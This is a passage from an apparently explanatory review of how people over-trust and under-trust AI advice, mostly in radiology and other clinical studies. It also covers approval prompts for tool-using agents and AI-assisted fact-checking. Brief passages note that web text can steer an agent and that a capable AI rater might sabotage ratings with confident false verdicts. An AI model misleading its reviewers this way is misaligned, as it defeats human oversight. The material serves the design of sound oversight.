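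Those experiments used a chat assistant to explain a separate model. When a language model gives the advice itself, the user's question can change that advice. The professor hint in Young's experiment changed thousands of answers, and in Everett and colleagues' trial the model's list often repeated the physician's own diagnoses. A doctor who asks "Couldn't it be pneumonia?" may get pneumonia as the answer, with good reasons for it. She would probably learn more by asking which test result would rule out the model's diagnosis, because she can check the reply against the patient's records.

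### Agents that ask permission

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to edit files, run commands or send emails. Before some of these actions, the software shows the user what the agent is about to do and proceeds only if she approves. It usually allows harmless actions, such as reading a file, without approval, and users can often choose to allow other actions too or turn off the approval requests.

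Approving an agent's action is harder than it looks. A radiologist who receives a label can form her own opinion from the scan, but a programmer asked to approve a command has often been doing something else and may know the command's purpose only from the agent's description. Text on a web page can influence the agent, much as Young's hints influenced answers, and the description may not mention this. The approval prompt should therefore show the command itself and what it will change.

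Frequent prompts also make checking a poor use of time. Suppose a programmer gets 200 prompts a day, a proper check takes 20 seconds, and one action in 1,000 would cause damage that takes two hours to repair. Checking every prompt would take her about 67 minutes a day and save an average of 24 minutes of repairs. The same trade-off explained over-reliance in the maze experiments. She will soon approve prompts without reading them, and because this will almost never cause damage, the habit will grow stronger.

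The habit of quick approval becomes dangerous when the stakes rise. If an action has a one in 1,000 chance of deleting customer data and causing 100 hours of work, it is worth spending six minutes to check it. But the prompt looks like the others, so the user is likely to approve it just as quickly.

Asking less often can therefore make approval more effective. Suppose the software could tell that all the harmful actions were among ten of the 200 daily prompts. Each of those ten would have a 1 in 50 chance of being harmful, and checking it would save 144 seconds on average, so she would have a good reason to do it. She would spend 200 seconds a day on checks instead of 4,000. The other actions could run in a closed environment where they can't cause lasting damage.

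Letting software decide which actions need the user's approval is a form of deferral and has the same weakness, because nobody looks at an action that the software wrongly classes as harmless. Asking the user to approve a plan at the start also reduces the number of prompts. She can compare a plan with what she wanted more easily than she can judge a single command, but the agent may later depart from the plan.

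An organisation can't tell from the approval rate alone whether its staff check an AI model's actions before approving them. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, someone who rejects only the harmful actions has an approval rate of 99.9%, close to the 100% of someone who approves everything without reading it. The organisation would learn more from how long people look at risky requests and how often they later undo something they approved.

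### Rating work that is hard to check

An agent can also produce more work than anyone can review, or work that the reviewer doesn't understand. AI developers have this problem when they train models, because training depends partly on people's ratings of outputs. If raters can't spot a false statement, training can reward answers that only look right.

AI raters are an alternative, and in Jain and colleagues' experiments the AI fact-checker was more accurate than the people. They still argue for keeping people involved, because people may have strengths that the AI lacks and only people can say what they want in a new situation. A more capable AI rater might also sabotage the ratings. Jain and colleagues therefore want to combine the two by using AI to help people judge AI, which they call amplified oversight.

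The fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected passages and gave a verdict. It ran 50 times on each sentence, and its final verdict was the most common one. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict. Across all 1,918 sentences, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people.

The researchers then accepted the fact-checker's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used the people's majority vote for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%, so using the people's votes raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3%. When the people could also see the fact-checker's evidence, they were right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. The combination therefore achieved synergy even though the AI was the stronger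 member, a situation in which teams usually do worse than the AI alone.

Some of the last gain may have come from practice. The people who saw the evidence took part after the unassisted group, and many could have rated sentences before. In a later round, unassisted raters scored 82.7% individually on the whole set, up from 75.1% in the first round. Combining their ratings with the fact-checker's gave 90.3%, even though the raters hadn't seen its evidence. By then, showing raters the evidence made no significant difference to accuracy on the difficult sentences, and showing them the reasoning, verdicts and confidence lowered it. An organisation that gives its reviewers an assistant should therefore keep testing whether they still need it. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the results are probably slightly better than they would be on new ones.

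The larger limitation is that people see only the sentences on which the fact-checker is unsure. It made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were on sentences it rated with higher confidence. Even perfect human raters would have missed those, so total accuracy would have reached only about 93.5%. The method also offers little protection against the sabotage that Jain and colleagues worry about, because a dishonest fact-checker could give false verdicts with high confidence. Having people also check a random sample of the confident verdicts would help with both problems.

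The experiment could measure accuracy only because careful human raters had established the right answer for every sentence. For work that no person can judge reliably, there would be no such answers, so nobody could calculate how confident the AI must be before people should accept its verdict.

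## How over-trust and under-trust arise

In the knee MRI study, radiologists rejected 84% of the advice that would have corrected them. In a mammogram experiment, radiologists who saw a wrong suggestion mostly gave a wrong grade. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes algorithm aversion and automation bias as opposite effects. They have different causes, though, and the same radiologist can show both in one day.

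### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the mammogram experiment. In it, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI program. The researchers had in fact chosen the suggestions, so that the first 10 were all right and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes in the table come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The last two columns give the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly.

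| Experience | Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3 | 45.5 |

The drop is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't show how much harm to expect in a clinic. Sánchez points out that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 is far more than a program in clinical use would make, and that no patient depended on the grades. The table also compares mammograms that had right suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have graded the same images alone. If the right suggestions helped them, their unaided accuracy was below 80%, and wrong suggestions lowered it by less than the table implies.

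The same figures also show a good deal of under-reliance. When the program suggested the right grade, radiologists at every level still chose a different one about a fifth of the time. If these rates held for a program that was wrong on only 5 of 100 mammograms, an inexperienced radiologist would misgrade about 19 mammograms on which the suggestion was right and 4 on which it was wrong. Rejecting right advice could therefore be the more frequent mistake in ordinary use, though the rates might well change with a better program, and a grade that is one step off is often less serious than a missed cancer.

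### Why people accept wrong advice

One cause is that checking an answer can take more effort than a correct answer is worth to the person, as the maze experiments showed. In the mammogram experiment, the average time per image fell over the session. Radiologists may have been checking less, although people also speed up as they get used to a program.

Cancers that a program failed to mark provide stronger evidence. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time. They seem to have treated the absence of a mark as a reason to search less. The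 study was small, and its cases included far more AI errors than usual. Still, an unmarked cancer is more worrying than a false alarm because nothing prompts the reader to look again.

Anchoring can mislead even someone who checks the advice. In *Nothing works without the doctor*, a physician who had tried a risk-prediction program said that it "immediately gives me a direction in which I think". Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Part of what researchers call automation bias is therefore how people ordinarily take advice.

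People may also take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the model is competent. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online participants to judge whether a tutor's praise of a student was effective. GPT-4 supplied a label, which the researchers arranged to be right on 80% of the items. When people also saw the model's written reasons, they accepted more of its advice, whether it was right or wrong. Among the tutors, the error rate rose from 66% to 75% on items with a wrong label and fell from 21% to 16% on items with a right label. Highlighting words in the text had neither effect.

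The tutors took about 10 seconds per item when they were given written reasons and 6 seconds when they were given only the label. They probably read the reasons, so laziness alone can't explain why they accepted more wrong labels. This fits the finding that people trust empty placebo explanations about as much as real ones.

The remaining cause is a run of right advice. According to Health Imaging, Dratsch and colleagues worried that radiologists who had come to trust a program might start "mindlessly following" it. Ten right suggestions in a row are some evidence that a program is good, but weaker evidence than they seem. A program that is right 95% of the time produces such a run 60% of the time, and one that is right 88% of the time does so 28% of the time. The run therefore hardly helps a radiologist tell the two apart, although the second makes more than twice as many mistakes.

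Of the four causes, runs of right suggestions have the weakest support, and it is less clear whether they cause over-reliance. Every radiologist in the mammogram experiment saw the same ten right suggestions first, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without them. *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes a study that varied the order in which physicians saw right and wrong suggestions, and the order did not affect how readily they accepted later ones.

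### A biased model with its reasons on display

Explanations were supposed to let a doctor notice when a model relies on the wrong thing. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to have caused each patient's breathing failure.

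Each clinician saw two cases without AI, then three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heat map of the chest X-ray. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from a baseline of 73.0%.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
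|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps reduced the harm from the biased models by 2.3 points, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Without heat maps, clinicians would do better with no AI if more than about one prediction in five were biased in this way.

The heat maps did contain a clue to the model's bias. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of patients over 80. But a heat map shows only where the model is looking, not why. To reject the prediction, a clinician had to notice that bone was irrelevant to pneumonia, guess that the model was using it as a sign of age, and decide that this made the prediction unreliable. Jabbour similarly says that clinicians have to understand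 both the explanation and what it is communicating. The experiment gives no sign that the heat maps made over-reliance worse, as the written reasons did in Chen and colleagues' study, but they did not help clinicians catch the biased predictions, which was the reason for showing them.

### Outcomes that contradict the advice

If doctors can't see an error in the explanation, they might learn about it from what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with 223 physicians recruited online. Each treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physicians chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked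 equally well in both groups.

In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so its effect was 50 percentage points. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. Afterwards, physicians rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100.

| | Useful drug (105 physicians) | Useless drug (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave drug to "high sensitivity" patients | 89% | 78% |
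| Gave drug to "low sensitivity" patients | 56% | 37% |
| Rating for "high sensitivity" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rating for "low sensitivity" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' choices made the false labels look true. They treated more of the "high sensitivity" patients, so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the other group. A physician who only counted recoveries under each label would have concluded that the AI was right. To check the labels, she had to compare treated with untreated patients within each group, but because she had followed the labels, the "high sensitivity" group had few untreated patients.

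This excuse doesn't apply to the second experiment, where recovery didn't depend on treatment. Even with only sixty patients, a physician who treated the average number and compared all treated with all untreated patients would usually have put the effect within 24 points of zero. The average ratings were 67.6 for "high sensitivity" patients and 47.2 for the others. The rating for "high sensitivity" patients was also almost the same for the useful and the useless drug, and close to the 70% of treated patients who recovered in both experiments. Perhaps the physicians rated how often treated patients got better and ignored the untreated ones. That would explain why the ratings were high overall, and the AI's label would explain the 20-point gap between the groups.

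Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in internet volunteers. They acknowledge that deferring to a classification may be sensible for a doctor who knows nothing about a disease, and that the participants may have assumed someone had validated the system. This is a better justification for the physicians' choices of whom to treat than for their ratings, which asked what they had seen. The result also gives less reason to hope that outcome feedback will teach people when to distrust a model. The physicians received immediate and complete feedback, which radiologists never do, and on average they did not use it to correct the label.

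### Losing faith after a mistake

People can also lose trust in a model after seeing it make mistakes, a reaction that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named in *Algorithm aversion* (2015). Their participants first saw a statistical model make forecasts, a person make them, both, or neither. They then chose whether their payment would depend on the model's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistakes.

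This matters because the model is certain to make mistakes. In the example of 100 scans, it makes 12 errors and the radiologist makes 20. If she stops using the model because it makes mistakes, she will be relying on her own less accurate judgment.

A radiologist also learns about some errors sooner than others. If she recalls a woman because of the model's mark and the biopsy finds no cancer, she learns about the false alarm within weeks. If she overrules a correct mark, the cancer may not be found for a year or more, and perhaps at another hospital. A radiologist who already doubts the model will therefore see many of its false alarms and few of the cancers it was right about, which will strengthen her doubts, much as the physicians' choices seemed to confirm the false labels.

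Bad experiences with an older system can also make people distrust a new one. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, researchers recorded radiologists' past use of detection software because a senior colleague had said that many had had bad experiences with it and might therefore distrust AI.

Logg, Minson and Moore found the reverse tendency in 2019 and called it *Algorithm appreciation*. People estimated quantities such as a person's weight from a photograph, saw advice, and could revise their estimate. The advice was the same for everyone, but some believed it came from an algorithm and others from people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards it:

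weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 70 kg, sees advice of 80 kg and settles on 76 kg has moved 0.6 of the way toward the advice, so they gave it a weight of 0.6. People gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. This preference was weaker when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced forecasters gave algorithms less weight than laypeople did, which made the forecasters less accurate.

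The two findings are compatible, because Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had watched the algorithm fail and Logg and colleagues' participants had not. People also seem to favour an algorithm more when the alternative is a stranger's judgement than when it is their own. On this reading, junior hospital staff would start out trusting a new model more than senior staff would, and people would trust it less after each error they noticed.

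### Giving a good probability too little weight

Doctors can under-rely on a model without rejecting it. In an experiment, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz asked 227 radiologists to estimate the probability of findings on chest X-rays, with and without seeing an AI's probabilities. According to Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues (2026), in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, the AI distinguished patients with a finding from those without it better than 78% of the radiologists did, and its probabilities were more accurate than those of 90% of them. Yet seeing the AI's probabilities did not reliably improve the radiologists' diagnoses, because they gave them too little weight relative to their own impressions.

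Suppose that half of a set of patients have fluid around the lungs. From the image alone, a radiologist puts the chance for one patient at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. A well-calibrated AI says 90%. In such a set, the AI gives that figure nine times as often to patients with fluid as to patients without it. If the AI's evidence is independent of hers, she should calculate

new odds = her odds × 9^w

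with w equal to 1. Her odds become 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, a probability of 69%. A radiologist who gives the AI half the weight it deserves uses w = 0.5, so her odds become 0.75 and her probability 43%. She has moved a long way towards the AI and still reaches the wrong side of 50%.

The radiologists also made a mistake in the other direction, by treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own although both came from the same image. If the AI's evidence partly duplicates what the radiologist has already seen, the right w is below 1. The best weight therefore depends on how much the two sets of evidence overlap, and few people could work it out while reading scans. Ramesh and colleagues report that errors fell by 10 percentage points when the clinician was uncertain and the AI confident, which is when the AI's evidence should count most.

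### When the explanation looks wrong

An explanation can also lead people to trust a model less than they should. In *Nothing works without the doctor*, physicians who could no longer follow the system's rationale distanced themselves from the system and often went back to their own assessment. Many already preferred to complete their own assessment first. The interviews can't show how often the advice they set aside was right.

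A radiologist may see a correct label with a heat map centred on healthy tissue. The model may have used a cue that she doesn't know, the heat-map method may have misreported the model, or the model may have got the right answer by accident. She can't tell which from the screen. Rejecting advice with an odd map is reasonable if odd maps come mainly with wrong labels. In the example of 100 scans, only the model was right on 16 and only the radiologist on 8. Keeping her own answer whenever the map looks odd helps her only if odd maps are more than twice as common among the 8 as among the 16. If they are equally common, she gives up two right answers for every wrong one she avoids.

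It is uncertain how often people reject an AI's answer because its explanation seems odd. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the AI's answer was right but its explanation was flawed. Most participants tried to make sense of the explanation rather than doubt the answer. They were more likely to question the AI when its visual and written explanations contradicted each other. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians did not reject the biased predictions even though the heat maps highlighted irrelevant bone. So people don't reliably reject an AI's answer when its explanation is odd, even when they should. The physicians' accounts are the main evidence that they sometimes do.

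### Whether expertise protects

Dratsch and colleagues' results suggest that experience helps. The very experienced radiologists did better than the inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong (45.5% against 19.8%) and no worse when it was right. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar pattern. Nine readers examined brain scans on which the AI had marked aneurysms that weren't there. The inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. The figures were 60% and 47% for moderately experienced readers, and 63% both times for very experienced readers.

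A third study had a more dramatic result, but it also had few experts. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, gave 21 clinicians real case notes with suggestions from a program that looks for signs of autism. When the program was wrong, trainees were right 0% of the time and fully trained clinicians 67%. Judging from the published percentages, this compares four decisions by trainees with six by trained clinicians. When the program was right, trained clinicians were right 56% of the time and trainees 69%, so the trained clinicians may have rejected more good advice.

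Chen and colleagues' larger sample shows this trade-off more clearly. The table gives percentages for the same people on items where they saw only the AI's label and on items without AI.

| | Tutors, no AI | Tutors, AI label | Others, no AI | Others, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on items where the label was wrong | 51.6 | 66.0 | 53.6 | 75.5 |
| Errors on items where the label was right | 25.1 | 20.6 | 22.3 | 13.4 |
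| Overall accuracy | 69.6 | 70.3 | 71.4 | 74.2 |

A wrong label raised the error rate by 14 points for tutors and 22 for the other participants. A right label lowered it by about 5 points for tutors and 9 for the others. Both kinds of label influenced the tutors less, so they were more stubborn but no better at telling right labels from wrong ones. They were also no better at the task alone and were aged 18 to 29, so the study is weak evidence about real experts. It may be good evidence about people who only think they are more expert than the machine.

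Participants in Vinas and colleagues' experiments averaged more than ten years in medicine, but this experience gave them no visible protection against over-trust. Training in AI doesn't guarantee protection either. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberately flawed advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. A follow-up to the chest X-ray experiment, with 140 radiologists, found that years of experience, specialism and familiarity with AI did not reliably predict who would benefit from its help.

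Expertise may protect people from a model's errors only when they can judge the case without the model, which would explain these results. A senior radiologist can look at the mammogram and see that a grade is wrong. Similarly, in the skin-disease study described earlier, primary care physicians kept their accuracy when the AI was wrong and laypeople did not. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments, however, had no symptoms or scans to examine. They could have found the error only by keeping count, which medical training doesn't make much easier.

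People's stated views on AI poorly predict whether they will over-trust or under-trust it. In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of 833 students agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail over a well-tested and accurate algorithm. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions might well have said the same beforehand. Vinas and colleagues found that neither physicians' attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought the system was significantly affected how they gave the drug. *Do as AI say*, an experiment on diagnostic advice, found that physicians varied in how they used the same advice, and its sample leaned towards less experienced doctors. Hospitals therefore need to look at each person's decisions and not assume that seniority predicts them.

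### Signs in the record

How often people agree with a model's advice overall shows little about whether they trust it too much or too little, just as how often they approve an agent's actions does. Most of the useful signs require knowing which advice was right.

They also need many cases. In the example of 100 scans, the radiologist had only 8 chances to give up a right answer for wrong advice and did so twice, so her true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 65%. A hospital should collect several hundred cases before it draws conclusions about one person, and check that no single type of scan explains the pattern.

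| What to compare in the log | Sign of over-trust | Sign of under-trust |
|---|---|---|
| First answer, advice, final answer and outcome | She often gives up right answers for wrong advice | She often keeps wrong answers against right advice |
| Cases with advice and similar cases read without it | When the advice is wrong, she is much less accurate than she is alone | When the advice is right, she is hardly more accurate than she is alone |
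| The model's marks and her own findings | She reports fewer findings outside the marks than she did before the model arrived | She dismisses most marks, and later tests confirm many of them |
| High-confidence and low-confidence advice | She accepts both equally often | She rejects both equally often |
| Time spent on agreements and disagreements | Disagreements take no longer, and she usually switches | Disagreements take no longer, and she usually keeps her answer |
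| Before and after an error she knows about | She accepts the same kind of advice as readily as before | She accepts less advice of every kind, even where the model has been reliable |
| Cases with ordinary and odd explanations | She accepts both equally often, although the odd ones usually come with wrong advice | She rejects the odd ones, although the advice is usually right |

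## Reducing over-trust without causing under-trust

If the hospital sees in the log that radiologists often give up right answers for wrong advice, it will want them to question the model more. But people who learn to question wrong advice usually question right advice more often too, and an accurate model gives far more right advice than wrong. In the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, they found that interventions improved it in 7, worsened it in 5 and had no clear effect in 6.

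### The break-even point

Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases. A radiologist follows it on 60 of the 100 cases where it is wrong and rejects it on 45 of the 900 where it is right. The hospital then changes the display, which cuts her over-reliance from 60% to 30% but raises her under-reliance from 5% to 9%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice (of 100) | 60 | 30 |
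| Rejected right advice (of 900) | 45 | 81 |
| Total errors | 105 | 111 |
| Accuracy | 89.5% | 88.9% |

The change avoids 30 errors and adds 36, so the team gets slightly worse. It would have broken even if under-reliance had risen by 3.3 points, because 3.3% of 900 is 30. In general, a remedy raises accuracy only if

(1 − p) × fall in over-reliance > p × rise in under-reliance

where p is the share of cases on which the model is right. At 90%, over-reliance has to fall by more than 9 points for every point that under-reliance rises. At 60% it has to fall by only 1.5 points, and at 99% by 99. On questions with more than two possible answers the requirement is stricter, because someone who rejects wrong advice may choose another wrong answer.

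If following wrong advice does k times as much harm as rejecting right advice, the left side should be multiplied by k. The change in the example is then worth making if k exceeds 1.2. k depends on the model's label. A radiologist who follows a wrong "clear" label misses a cancer, while one who rejects a right "clear" label recalls a healthy woman. With a "suspicious" label, these harms are reversed. A hospital should do the calculation separately for each label, and may find that extra checks are worthwhile for only one of them.

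The formula also gives a reason to apply a remedy only where the model is weak. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 scans show scarred tissue, and the model is right on only 60 of these. If the hospital changes the display only for those 100 scans, and the two rates change as before, the radiologist avoids 12 errors and adds 2 or 3. She makes about 10 fewer errors, instead of 6 more.

### Making people think first

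Cognitive forcing is meant to stop people from accepting advice out of habit. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 online participants. For each photographed meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them after giving their own answer, after a 30-second wait, or only if they clicked a button.

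The three versions did not differ significantly from each other, so the table combines them. It gives percentages for the choice of which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Right ingredient, meals where the AI was wrong | 49 | 8 | 27 |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64 | 48 |

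Forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter but left overall accuracy almost unchanged. The averages imply that it lowered accuracy from about 72% to about 67% on the meals where the AI was right. If this rough estimate holds, forcing raises overall accuracy only when the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, forcing would add 19 right answers per 1,000 cases and lose about 45.

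In the study by Buçinca and colleagues, average ratings for trust and preference did not differ significantly between forcing and immediate advice, although the paper stresses that people disliked the designs that worked best. Participants found forcing more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Those who trusted and liked the AI more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

They also warn that forcing mainly helps people who enjoy mental effort. When participants had to get both ingredients right on meals where the AI was wrong, forcing raised the success rate from 2% to 11% for people who enjoy such effort and from 3% to 6% for the rest. But on the easier task of finding the ingredient to remove, both groups gained about equally.

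Since the three versions worked about equally well, a hospital can choose among them on other grounds. Asking radiologists for a first answer gives the hospital the record it needs to measure reliance. A 30-second wait adds little time if the radiologist reads the scan in the meantime. Advice on request adds the least time, but a radiologist in a hurry may click the button immediately on every scan.

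Experts who must answer before seeing an AI's advice may ignore that advice even when it is good. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies in which radiologists who answered first were less likely to use an AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), interrupting people too much can also increase their mental load and make them perform worse.

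A milder form of forcing gives people part of an explanation and leaves them to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network and one in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone received a suggested solution with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full explanation.

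People given partial explanations followed wrong suggestions less often than people given none, but more often than people given full ones, so holding part of the explanation back had no benefit. A full explanation probably made these answers easy to check, as the drawn routes did in the maze experiments. Partial explanations may still be useful when a full one would take too long to read, but the experiments did not show this.

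de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, who led those experiments, adds that participants made the effort when they felt able to solve the problem themselves and otherwise relied on the suggestion. Forcing may therefore do least on the hardest cases, where people are least able to spot an error.

### Evidence without a recommendation

With cognitive forcing, people usually still see a recommendation eventually. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes leaving it out. In its framework, "evaluative AI", the system can help rule out unlikely options or suggest new ones. The person then chooses an option to examine, and the system shows the evidence for and against it. A radiologist could ask what on the scan supports or contradicts "benign", then ask the same about "malignant". With no recommendation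 to anchor on, she has more reason to look at the evidence.

Le and colleagues tested this idea with a measure called the weight of evidence:

weight = log (share of cases with this feature among cases where the option is true / share among all other cases)

For example, if 60% of cheap houses are more than 60 years old but only 20% of other houses are, learning that a house is 70 years old triples the odds that it is cheap. The weight is the natural log of 3, or about 1.1. A positive weight supports the option, and a negative one counts against it.

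In their experiment, 302 people judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The model was right on half of them. Two of the groups never saw the model's answers, so for them the table shows how often their answers matched the model's when it was wrong and differed from the model's when it was right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability people gave their answer of being right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better.

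| What participants saw | Matched the model when it was wrong | Differed when it was right | Brier score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer and the evidence about it | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.290 | 17.9 |
| The same evidence without the answer | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.295 | 18.6 |
| Evidence for and against all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.267 | 18.1 |

People with evidence on all three prices took no longer than the others and had the best Brier scores. People who saw evidence without knowing which price it referred to did badly, and many of them ignored it and relied on what they already knew about houses.

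Le and colleagues describe the 6.6-point rise in under-reliance as small. Over-reliance fell by 20.6 points, so the trade-off is good for a model that is right half the time. But even if everyone who stopped following a wrong answer chose the right one, the same changes would lower accuracy once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. With a model that is right 90% of the time, they would prevent at most 21 errors per 1,000 cases and add about 60, assuming the rates stayed the same.

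Evidence can also mislead by itself. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and participants chose that, but the actual price was high. If the model misread the scan, a radiologist would have the same problem, because the model's evidence would come from that misreading.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) used a version that shows evidence only if the user asks for it. This gives the user more control, as Miller intended, but also lets her look only at evidence for the option she already prefers. One favourable experiment on house prices does not justify removing AI recommendations from a clinic.

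### Explanations aimed at the likely mistake

A contrastive explanation gives the reasons why the model's answer is better than the one the user would probably have chosen. For example, if many people would recommend Pilates to someone who wants to lose weight, the explanation could be that jogging is better because it is cardio exercise and Pilates isn't. Covering only this difference makes the explanation shorter than a full one and may fill the gap in the user's knowledge.

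For *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues trained a model on laypeople's unaided choices to predict their mistakes. They then asked 628 people to choose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional characters. Participants judged 5 cases alone, 14 with their group's form of help, and 5 more alone. The AI was right on 10 of the 14. The table shows how often participants were right on the last 5 cases, adjusted for how well they did at the start.

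| Help during the 14 cases | Right afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random alternative | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own first answer | 43% |
| Contrast with the predicted mistake | 47% |

Participants who saw a contrast with the predicted mistake learned significantly more than those who saw ordinary explanations, and their accuracy during the 14 cases was no lower. They also felt more competent and independent than participants who had to give a first answer. But the 8-point gain is less than half a question out of five, and nobody tested whether it lasted.

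This is an indirect remedy for over-trust. It could help because people catch a model's errors best when they can judge the case without the model, but it can't correct an error as it happens. When the AI in this experiment was wrong, the display compared its answer with another wrong answer. A hospital would also need records of its own staff's mistakes, because radiologists' mistakes are unlikely to resemble laypeople's.

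### Confidence figures and selective advice

A confidence figure should help people decide which advice to check, but it can be well calibrated overall but wrong for some groups. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence on 100 scans and is right on 90 of them. It may be right on 76 of 80 ordinary scans (95%) but only 14 of 20 scans of dense breasts (70%). A radiologist who trusts the figure will over-rely on the model for dense breasts and check ordinary scans too often. Developers can adjust a model's confidence figures to match its past results, for instance with temperature scaling, which divides its raw scores by a single number. Using the same number for all scans can't fix this problem, so the hospital should check calibration for each group.

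In the visual puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, students who saw a model's probabilities corrected 37.5% of its wrong answers and accepted 75.8% of its right ones. Students who saw written explanations corrected 16.2% and accepted 84.2%. The differences could be due to chance, and the two groups saw answers from different models.

Cohen and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if software had accepted the AI's answer whenever its two highest probabilities were far enough apart, and otherwise kept the student's. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. The rule would have accepted 95.0% of the AI's right answers but corrected only 31.2% of its wrong ones, so all the gain came from reducing under-reliance. They worked out the rule after the experiment, using the answers of 20 students, so it may do worse on new cases.

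A more selective system could show advice only when the person is unsure and the model is sure. Suppose a radiologist is unsure about 200 of 1,000 scans. The model is sure about 100 of those and right on 95, while she alone would have been right on 60. If she follows the advice on all 100, her errors fall from 40 to 5. She sees no advice on the other 900 scans, so it can't mislead her there.

One drawback of selective display is that the model can't help a clinician when she is confident and wrong. She also has to spend time recording her answer and confidence on every scan. If she says she is unsure and no advice appears, she may infer that the scan is difficult. The earlier finding that AI probabilities helped most when the clinician was uncertain and the AI was confident supports selective display, but isn't a test of it.

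### Training on the model's weaknesses

A hospital can also teach radiologists where the model tends to fail, for example by showing them past scans with scarred tissue that it misread. This could take little of their time, because the training lasts an hour or two and they would then check only the kinds of scan that need it.

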